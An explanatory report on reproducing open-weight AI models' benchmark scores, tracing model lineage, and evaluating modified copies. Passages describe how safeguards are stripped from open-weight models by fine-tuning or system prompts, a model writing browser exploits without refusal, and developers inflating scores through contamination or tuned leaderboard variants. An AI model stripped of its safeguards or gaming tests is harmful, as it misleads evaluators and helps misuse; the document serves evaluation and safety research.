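Outside testers have rerun enough published scores to give some idea of how often these faults matter. On well-known public benchmarks, a careful tester usually gets close to the developer's score. Reuel and colleagues found gaps of more than five points in about half of their comparisons, but they compared any two reports of the same metric, even when the settings differed. Disagreements are larger on tests that the developer didn't choose.

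### Eight published scores on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that most people outside the field get wrong. Epoch AI compared its own scores with the published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The first four models in the table are open-weight.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
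|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |

The standard error is a measure of how far Epoch AI's score might be off by chance. For each model, Epoch AI calculated

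z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error,

and would have treated a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 as a real discrepancy. No model went beyond 1.0 in either direction, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

This test is lenient, since Meta could have claimed 72.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, more than five points above Epoch AI's result, and still passed. Most of the uncertainty probably comes from having only 198 questions. Both sides used the same ones, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores, and a narrower margin would have been fairer. Mistral never published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores, which the developers published themselves, average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. Chance or slightly favourable settings could explain that gap, but its small size makes it unlikely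 that many developers invented their scores.

Scores are also easier to reproduce on GPQA Diamond than on most benchmarks. The model reads a short question and picks a letter, so there are no tools to set up incorrectly and there is little room to dispute the scoring. If a developer had trained its model on the questions, Epoch AI's rerun would have reproduced the inflated score.

### How an outsider reproduced gpt-oss-20b's scores

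Tests of agents are much harder to repeat. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger one scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the smaller one 60.7%, both at the highest reasoning effort. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the larger model scored 26%. A reader who saw only its two scores might well have suspected OpenAI of making up the higher one.

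*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) traced the problem to the harness. OpenAI had published neither its harness nor a full list of the tools it gave the model. In the logs behind the leaderboard score, gpt-oss-120b called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the leaderboard's harness had no such tool. Mavrin guessed that the model had learned to call it in training, and set out to find which other tools the models would try to call.

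He first gave gpt-oss-20b 651 pieces of reasoning from old logs, with no tools defined, and recorded which tools it tried to call anyway. He then asked the model to list its tools. It named more than 170, most of them imaginary, so he kept only those it also called. For example, it sometimes described a tool named `write_file` but never used it. This left a command runner and four tools for listing, searching, opening and editing files.

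The model used these tools reliably only when Mavrin defined them in the system message. It was unreliable when he put the definitions where OpenAI's documentation recommends. He also wrote a harness that uses Harmony, the message format the model was trained on. Other programs convert Harmony into a more common format, which can distort the model's output.

| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
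|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

Three matches this close would be very unlikely if OpenAI had invented the scores. In the high-effort coding run, when the model ran out of room for text on a task, Mavrin restarted the task until the model gave a final answer. OpenAI's card doesn't say whether OpenAI did the same. Mavrin also didn't run gpt-oss-120b, so the harness is a likely but unproven explanation for that model's 36-point gap.

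Mavrin believes that nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the scores with tools before, so readers had no confirmation for more than half a year. Meanwhile, people who ran the model in an ordinary harness got poor results. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark for writing code that fits into an existing project, recorded about 25 formatting errors per task when gpt-oss-20b worked through a general-purpose agent. OpenAI's 60.7% is a fair measure of the model with the right tools, but many users wouldn't have had those tools.

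A larger study by Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion. They ran 38 open and closed models five times each on coding and command-line benchmarks, using one harness with small adjustments for each family of models. For instance, GPT models got the patch format that suits them, and the prompt encouraged Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls. Of the 66 published scores they could compare, 44 fell inside the 95% interval of the new runs, 17 fell below it, and 5 fell above it. The new runs therefore matched or beat the developer's score in 61 cases.

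Four of the five scores that Gupta and colleagues couldn't reach are on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's public containers include later versions of the code, the same fault that inflated IQuest-Coder's first score. This leak can raise a model's result by up to 6.9%. It may have raised the developers' scores, but the comparison can't establish that. Gupta and colleagues work for Amazon and designed their harness to get the most out of each model, so an ordinary user would probably match fewer of the scores.

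### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker than DeepSeek's own scores suggested. DeepSeek released a preview of this open-weight model on 24 April 2026 and the finished version in August, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI published its evaluation of the preview on 1 May. It judged that DeepSeek's scores put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

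| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
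| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Aggregate score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The aggregate score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the formula accounts for each task's difficulty, CAISI can put models on the same scale even if they took different tests. It then converts the abilities to an Elo scale, like the one used in chess, where a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds are about three times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about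 76% of the time. CAISI estimates the lag in months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by date and comparing the two trends.

CAISI ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a configuration error. On tasks with tools, every model ran in the same simple agent, a loop in which the model takes an action and receives the result. Every model also had the same budget of 500,000 "weighted" tokens for each SWE-bench task and 1 million for each PortBench task or hacking puzzle. Each output token counts as 1, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token counts another 0.02 each time the model processes it.

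The last part of that formula matters in long tasks, because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. Suppose a model writes 150,000 tokens, reads 400,000 different ones, and processes 20 million in total as the conversation grows. It uses

150,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 642,000

weighted tokens. That would exceed the budget for a SWE-bench task, even though the model wrote fairly little.

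### The dispute over the eight months

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) object that V4 Pro's low aggregate score comes mainly from the first three benchmarks in the table. The scores support them. V4 Pro averages 41% on those three, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6. On the other six, the models average 87.8% and 87.2% respectively, which fits CAISI's own reading of DeepSeek's numbers. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts as much as all the mathematics tests together.

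Still, a reasonable argument for relying on those three benchmarks is that harder tests can reveal differences that easier ones don't. Both models score above 90% on the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

Each of the three tests has a weakness. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated its results on the rest. On ARC-AGI-2, it averaged the scores for each task instead of using the official scoring method. This probably didn't put DeepSeek at a particular disadvantage, since the official scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are also about six points higher than CAISI's. PortBench is the most problematic because CAISI built it and keeps it private. Outsiders can look for broken tasks in a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Pro, but not in PortBench. The detailed description CAISI has promised would help, but critics still couldn't inspect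 individual tasks.

Brand and Lambert also think that a simple agent with a fixed budget understates what models can do. Developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code. Programmers had used AI to convert Bun, a large JavaScript tool, from Zig to Rust, although PortBench's results might suggest that AI can't reliably move a program to another language. CAISI says that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent and budget. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the two gpt-oss models scored 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, well below the 60.7% and 62.4% that OpenAI published for the two models.

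However, every model in CAISI's comparison had the same agent and budget. To show that the eight-month lag is overstated, critics would need evidence that this setup hurts V4 Pro more than its American rivals. That is possible, since the gpt-oss results show that a harness can be much worse for one model than for another, but nobody has shown it for V4 Pro. Brand thinks open models are close behind closed ones, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

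CAISI responds to the suspicion of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and didn't choose them for their results. If so, it can't have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well. But readers can't verify this, and the suite does change, since none of the three decisive benchmarks was in the December evaluation. CAISI could let readers check its claim by publishing a dated list of benchmarks, or a digest of the list, before each model comes out.

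DeepSeek's own claim was also more modest than CAISI's summary suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the company's technical report as stating that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports the same estimate and adds that the gap feels larger. The developer and the outside tester therefore disagree by two to five months, rather than the six implied by "two months or eight".

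### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks later. The report presents Z.ai's claims alongside CAISI's findings, so their disagreements are easier to see.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it probably was. Z.ai also placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI's results don't support that. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% and 60.7%. GLM-5.2 was also well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

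The settings affected these scores too. For mathematics, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI also ran a lower-precision copy of the weights, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers, and checked that this copy could still reproduce Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. CAISI turned off the American models' usual safety filters to measure their full ability. The public can't use the unfiltered versions, so users might notice a smaller gap between the American models and Z.ai's on tasks that the filters block.

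Z.ai hadn't published any results on cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so there were no claims to check. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on a browser component, and the model never refused.

A second government joined this kind of testing in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, so critics can inspect the tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. Because two official scores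 for the same model differ by three points, small gaps between models should be read with caution, but a difference of that size hardly affects the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models.

### Public and private benchmarks

An analysis from May 2026 estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. This difference is consistent with developers training their models to do well on public benchmarks.

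The estimate draws on 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private. For each, the analysts set thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. They noted when a closed model first passed each threshold and how long an open model took to follow. For instance, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysis contains about 110 such gaps.

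This is suggestive evidence that public scores flatter open models, but there are several problems with it:

- Some of the public scores, especially from 2023 and 2024, are the developers' own.
- Several of the "private" benchmarks aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, for example, which might have helped closed models pass its thresholds early and so exaggerated the private gap.
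- Testers often run open models through hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty installation there would lower the open models' scores.
- Not every benchmark had tested every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgement about which gaps to keep, and the analysts overruled some of its decisions.
- The private tests measure different things. All the benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private, so open models may simply be weaker at reasoning.

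Other estimates mostly fall between the two ranges or near the lower one. Brand and Lambert cite a gap of 3 to 7 months on Epoch AI's index, which also combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves for *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) and found that recent open models took about 5 to 6 months to match the first strong agent models. They thank Brand for helping to choose and check the benchmarks, so their result isn't fully independent of his criticism of CAISI.

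The two sides agree on one model, though. Cloutier and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months, and CAISI judged the two models to be similar. Because they used different benchmarks and generally disagree about how close open models are, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Cloutier and colleagues don't fully trust their own ranking. Kimi K3 beat the closed model Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They warn that developers can raise a public score by training on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. The score then overstates how well the model handles other work, even though the model never sees the test items and so there is no contamination in the strict sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, adds that Moonshot AI ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, typically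 with many more tokens than its rivals used. He guesses that the model is about six months behind.

### Reflection 70B and Llama 4

Two older cases involved a more basic problem, which is that the published weights didn't perform like the model behind the claims.

After outside testers failed to get the advertised results from Reflection 70B in September 2024, volunteers compared its weights with those of existing models. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, say this comparison discredited the claims, and complain that such investigations depend on skilled volunteers having free time. Their tool automates the comparison by reading 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of the full 15 GB, and checking the samples against those from known base models. In a test on 15 models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates. The tool can show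 that a model presented as new is mostly an existing one, but it doesn't measure how well either performs.

The second case, in April 2025, involved LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and that version ranked second. Meta's announcement called it an experimental chat version, but the downloadable weights were for a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

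LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers, added the downloadable version to the site, and updated its leaderboard policies to put more emphasis on fair, reproducible evaluation. By contrast, Llama 4 Maverick's published score on GPQA Diamond was within three points of Epoch AI's. One accurate number in a release note is therefore only weak evidence that the others are accurate.

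### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a developer reports that Example-7B scores 81% on a coding benchmark, but an outside tester gets 60%. The four likely explanations are that the tester used different settings, the developer selected favourable results, the training data contained the answers, or the developer reported a false score.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
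|---|---|---|
| Different settings | The score recovers with the developer's harness, prompt and budget | The score stays low with all of these in place |
| Selection | The published run is real, but other runs or similar benchmarks gave lower scores | The model does equally well on tests that someone chose beforehand |
| Contamination | The public score is repeatable, but on new tasks the model drops further than its rivals | The model and its rivals drop by the same amount |
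| False reporting | No setup gives the score, and the developer can't produce records of the run | Complete records match the published weights |

It makes sense to check the settings first, because they are the easiest thing to check and a common cause of mismatched scores. The transcripts often contain clues. If Example-7B keeps calling a tool that doesn't exist, or its answers stop in mid-sentence, the harness or the token limit is probably the cause. Limits on computing resources can also affect scores. Gupta and colleagues found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, rose by roughly 5% to 10% when they removed its memory and time limits.

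The size of the gap doesn't reliably indicate its cause. The 36-point gap for gpt-oss-120b probably came from the test harness, while IQuest-Coder's score was off by only about five points because the model looked up answers.

Selection and contamination are harder to separate, because the developer's score may be repeatable in both cases. Suppose Example-7B scores 81% on the original benchmark every time. A tester could look for selection by running the model on several other established coding benchmarks that the release note leaves out, but would need new tasks of the same kind to look for contamination. PortBench can't settle this question for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, because it differs from SWE-bench Verified both in being private and in the kind of work it tests. A low score on it could mean that the developers trained too narrowly for public tests, or that the models are worse at rewriting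 whole programs.

Accusing a developer of false reporting requires the strongest evidence, because the charge is serious and a rerun can fail for many innocent reasons. Dated logs showing the model's answer to every task would be strong evidence in the developer's favour, but their absence proves little because most developers don't publish them. The most convincing evidence against a developer usually comes from the weights or from the developer itself, as it did with Rio 3.5.

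## Whether results still hold after the weights are changed

A tester who reproduces a developer's score normally uses the original weights and the recommended settings. Many users instead download a compressed copy, pay a company to host the model, or pick a version that a third party has trained further. For these users, Example-7B's 81% is the score of a model related to the one they are running.

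| Change | Does the digest of the weights change? | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No | Refusals, answer format, and the tasks the prompt affects |
| New chat template | No, unless the weight file also contains the template | Tool use, answer format, refusals |
| Hosting company's settings | The customer can't compute it | A sample of the benchmark, long inputs, tool use |
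| Quantisation | Yes | Benchmarks, especially long tasks, and refusals |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, unless the changes come in a separate file | Everything the user relies on, including safety |
| Merging | Yes | Everything, as for a new model |

### Prompts, templates and hosting

A system prompt is the instructions that whoever runs the model puts before every conversation. Changing it doesn't alter the developer's files, so every checksum still matches, but scores can move by several points. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without Z.ai's recommended prompt. A new prompt can also undermine a safety result. Example-7B might refuse a request by default but comply when a company's system prompt describes all its users as qualified chemists.

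A different chat template can do more damage, because the model may no longer detect where a message or tool call begins. The template usually has its own file and digest, but in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, it normally sits in the same file as the weights, so a mismatched digest doesn't show which of the two changed.

A hosting company makes these and other choices for its customers, including how precisely to store the weights, how long an input to accept, when to cut off an answer, and which program converts the model's output into tool calls. Customers can't inspect the weights file themselves. Even the developer's own service may not run its published weights at full precision, as CAISI suspected of Z.ai's service.

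A customer who doubts a host can rent a GPU, run the published weights on it, and give both copies the same 500 coding tasks. Suppose the customer's copy solves 405 and the host's solves 380, with 45 tasks solved only by the customer's copy and 20 only by the host's. If the two copies were equivalent, a split at least this uneven would occur well under 1% of the time. The host's setup is therefore almost certainly different, though the cause may be a short token limit rather than a cheaper model. If the host's copy had solved 400 tasks, chance could explain the gap.

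For tool use, counting the malformed tool calls from each copy of the model is an easier check, because nobody has to score the answers.

### Quantisation

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. A 4-bit copy has only 16 possible values for each weight, so the conversion software divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest step. If the steps in one block are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. A 7-billion-parameter model shrinks from about 14 GB to about 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop.

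The rounding errors are small. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples from a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the same weights in the original. They used the cosine,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an error of about 6% of the weights' overall size, since √(1 − 0.998²) ≈ 0.063.

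The effect of an error this size on a score is hard to predict. Most answers to short questions will stay the same, but in a long coding task one different token can lead the model to open a different file and never find the bug. On MMLU, the 4-bit copy that Schnabl and colleagues audited lost 7.5 points, partly because of a different context size, while the scores of Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models changed by no more than 1.6 points. A reader therefore can't subtract a fixed amount for quantisation and needs a score for the particular copy.

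There is less evidence on safety. In the same audit, the 4-bit copy gave 12 toxic answers to 500 prompts and the 16-bit model gave 13. The similarity is reassuring, but these counts are far too low to rule out a small change in the rate of toxic answers.

### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples to change what it does, so its scores can rise or fall by any amount. A copy of Example-7B fine-tuned on medical questions may do better on those and worse at coding.

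Some people publish only the changes, in a small separate file called an adapter. The original weights still match their published digest, but the combined model behaves differently, so a reader should check every file the program loads, not just the largest.

Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, according to research cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A company that fine-tunes Example-7B on its customer-service records therefore can't assume that the result of the 2,000 safety tests still holds. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. The same rule makes sense for anyone who modifies a model. If the developer later releases a safety fix, it reaches modified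 copies only if their owners adopt it, so test results for the fixed model may not hold for those copies.

Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models, which usually share a base. It needs no training, so anyone whose computer has enough memory can do it. But averaging two models' weights doesn't average their answers, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. If one parent scores 70% and the other 80%, the merged model could score less than either or more than both. It may also inherit memorised benchmark answers from one parent. The scores on the parents' model cards are a reason to try a merged model, but they don't show how well it works.

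### Estimating where a copy came from

Digests can't show that a modified copy is related to the original, and model pages often don't name the original. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Lineage tests instead compute a weight fingerprint, which changes only slightly when the weights do.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares a model's weights with those of known base models. It uses only a matrix's role, layer and size to choose which weights to read, so it samples two models of the same shape at exactly the same positions. It takes about half a million weights from each matrix it samples and computes their cosine with the matching base-model weights. It also compares the spread of the weights from layer to layer, the short vectors that rescale signals inside the network, and the matrices' largest singular values,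 which don't change when the weights are rearranged in certain ways. A statistical formula turns these comparisons into a probability. The tool reports a match at 90% or above and treats 50% to 90% as inconclusive.

In the test where modelDNA found the right parent for all 13 models, the lowest probability it gave a true parent was 94%. The highest it gave any of 107 unrelated pairs was 66%, so it made no false matches. But the test was small. By the same calculation as for zero failures in a safety test, the rate of false matches could be as high as 2.8%, or higher because many of the pairs have a model in common. Even at a rate of 1%, scanning a million unrelated models would produce 10,000 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir sensibly describe a match as "statistically consistent with derivation", not as proof of it.

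A negative result is weaker evidence than a match. SOLAR-10.7B extends a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA found no match because the layers no longer correspond. The tool also has trouble distinguishing a 4-bit copy of a base model from a lightly fine-tuned one, since rounding and light training change the weights by similar amounts. It can therefore identify the right parent without establishing whether the reader has a compressed original or a model with new behaviour.

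For a merged model, modelDNA estimates the proportion that each source model contributed. Its method resembles Nex-AGI's calculation for Rio 3.5, which subtracted the shared base to leave only the changes from each model's training. The maker of Monarch-7B, a mixture of three models, published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. From its samples alone, modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but it still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the three models were so alike. The user also has to supply the right candidate source models. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of a related model, AlphaMonarch-7B, off the list, the tool assigned a weight of 0.44 to one of its grandparents.

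### Disguised copies

Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the units inside its layers. The model gives the same answers as before, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this by multiplying matrices together. A typical block in a language model reads its input through one matrix, W_in, and writes its output through another, W_out. Shuffling the units between them changes these to PW_in and W_outPᵀ, where P is a matrix that only reorders. The product stays the same:

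(W_outPᵀ)(PW_in) = W_outW_in,

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Training gives these products a component in common even in unrelated models, namely a multiple of the identity. Thakur and Khoury subtract it, compute the cosine between what remains in the two models, and average over the blocks.

| Model compared with the original | Lineage score |
|---|---|
| Small test model, quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
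| Small test model, fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Small test model with 30% to 70% of its weights set to zero | 0.937 |
| Small new model that learned from the original's outputs | 0.002 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with Llama-2-7B | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B, compared with Llama-2-7B | 0.336 |
| Seven unrelated models, compared with Llama-2-7B | 0.0004 or less |

The scores separate related models from unrelated ones perfectly. Shuffling the units in public models changed the scores by less than one part in ten million, while ordinary cosine similarity lost over 93% of its signal. But the perfect separation is a weak guarantee because the table has only seven unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury's method treats a model as related if it scores higher than every unrelated model in the comparison. With n unrelated models, the method can guarantee only that the chance of a false match is at most 1/(n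 + 1), which is 12.5% for seven models.

The method works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width. A determined attacker can also lower the score. In one small test network, lowering it to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. Neither method could detect a new model trained on another model's outputs, because such training leaves no trace in the weights (fourth row of the table).

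Neither method shows which of two related models came first, because the comparison gives the same result in either order. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, add a third model from the same family. Suppose two people independently fine-tune the same parent. Seen from the parent, the two sets of changes usually point in unrelated directions, so their cosine is near 0. Seen from one of the children, the paths to the parent and to the other child both begin by undoing that child's own training, so they partly coincide. If the two sets of changes are equally large and at right angles, the cosine is

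1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. Li and colleagues tested this rule on 176 language models from 16 families and got 95.3% of the parent-child decisions right. They took the correct answers from the models' Hugging Face pages, so the figure depends on those pages being accurate. The rule can fail when one child has changed much less than the other and in a similar direction.

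Even a perfect lineage test wouldn't show how a copy behaves. Llama-2-7B-chat scores 0.995 against its base model, although Meta trained only the chat version to refuse harmful requests. Safety training can evidently change a model's answers a lot while barely changing its weights.

### Safety tests on modified copies

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Some training methods are meant to make a model resist the removal of its safety training, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can undo the current ones in minutes.

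Few users have the skill or the wish to remove a model's safeguards, but they don't have to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Example-7B's refusals can still prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, but we can't infer much from them about what a determined person could do with the weights.

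A safety claim for an open-weight model needs to cover what the model can do once it no longer refuses. Suppose evaluators ask Example-7B a set of questions that test dangerous knowledge. The original refuses nearly all of them and answers 2% correctly, while a copy with its safeguards removed answers 30% correctly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* calls this difference, 28 points here, the safety gap. It reports tests of biochemical and cyber abilities in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, in which the gap widened as the models grew. A developer therefore can't use a small model's result on such a test to claim that a larger version is safe.

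Like other capability tests, tests on modified copies give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. But they are far more informative than a refusal rate, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as necessary for assessing the worst case.

Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. UK AISI and its partners found this over ten times more effective against later harmful training than safeguards added at the end. But Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. A release note that mentions filtering should therefore also include a test of the modified model.

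### What developers test before release

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested a version modified for misuse. Its safety rules define a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, in cyber attacks, and in AI self-improvement. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that the ordinary model did not reach this level in any of these areas. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model for misuse in the first two areas, as an attacker might, using its own training software, which few attackers could match. Its internal safety group concluded that the modified model still fell short of High.

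OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR considered highly urgent. One of the six was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that METR thought especially important to the decision about the High level. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, so the outside review gives readers more reason to trust the method than the individual results.

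UK AISI recommends full-access audits, in which the auditor gets the weights and can modify the model. It counts these audits and training-data filtering among the most important techniques for open-weight models, but says future research could change this. It has also published a checklist of questions for summarising how a developer manages the risks of an open-weight release.

Few developers do anything comparable. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss the risks specific to open weights. They proposed a set of evaluation approaches for open-weight models and compared it with what developers had done for 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four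 of the criteria numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Developers hadn't agreed to these criteria, and some may have run tests they didn't publish. But readers can't take unpublished tests into account, so for most open-weight models a published refusal rate shouldn't count as evidence about modified copies.

### Is added risk the right measure?

Developers can reply that the worst case isn't what matters. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, another one makes little difference. On this view, the relevant measure is

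added risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

If the modified copy of Example-7B answers 30% of the dangerous questions correctly and an existing open model answers 29%, the release adds very little, despite the 28-point safety gap.

This is a good argument against demanding expensive tests of every small model. Tse and colleagues partly accept it, recommending intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and only light checks for those well below them. One of the two organisations behind their framework is Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and would have to follow it. OpenAI also used the argument for gpt-oss. On most of OpenAI's biology evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss-120b without being modified. This comparison could overstate the risk gpt-oss added, because the other models might also have improved with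 fine-tuning. It could also understate that risk, because a different model could have come close on each test, with no single model doing so on all of them.

A model that adds little risk may still be risky. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's results on a test of practical biology knowledge. gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below one of OpenAI's closed models, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These results support both the claim that gpt-oss added little and the worry that open models in general already contained a great deal of this knowledge.

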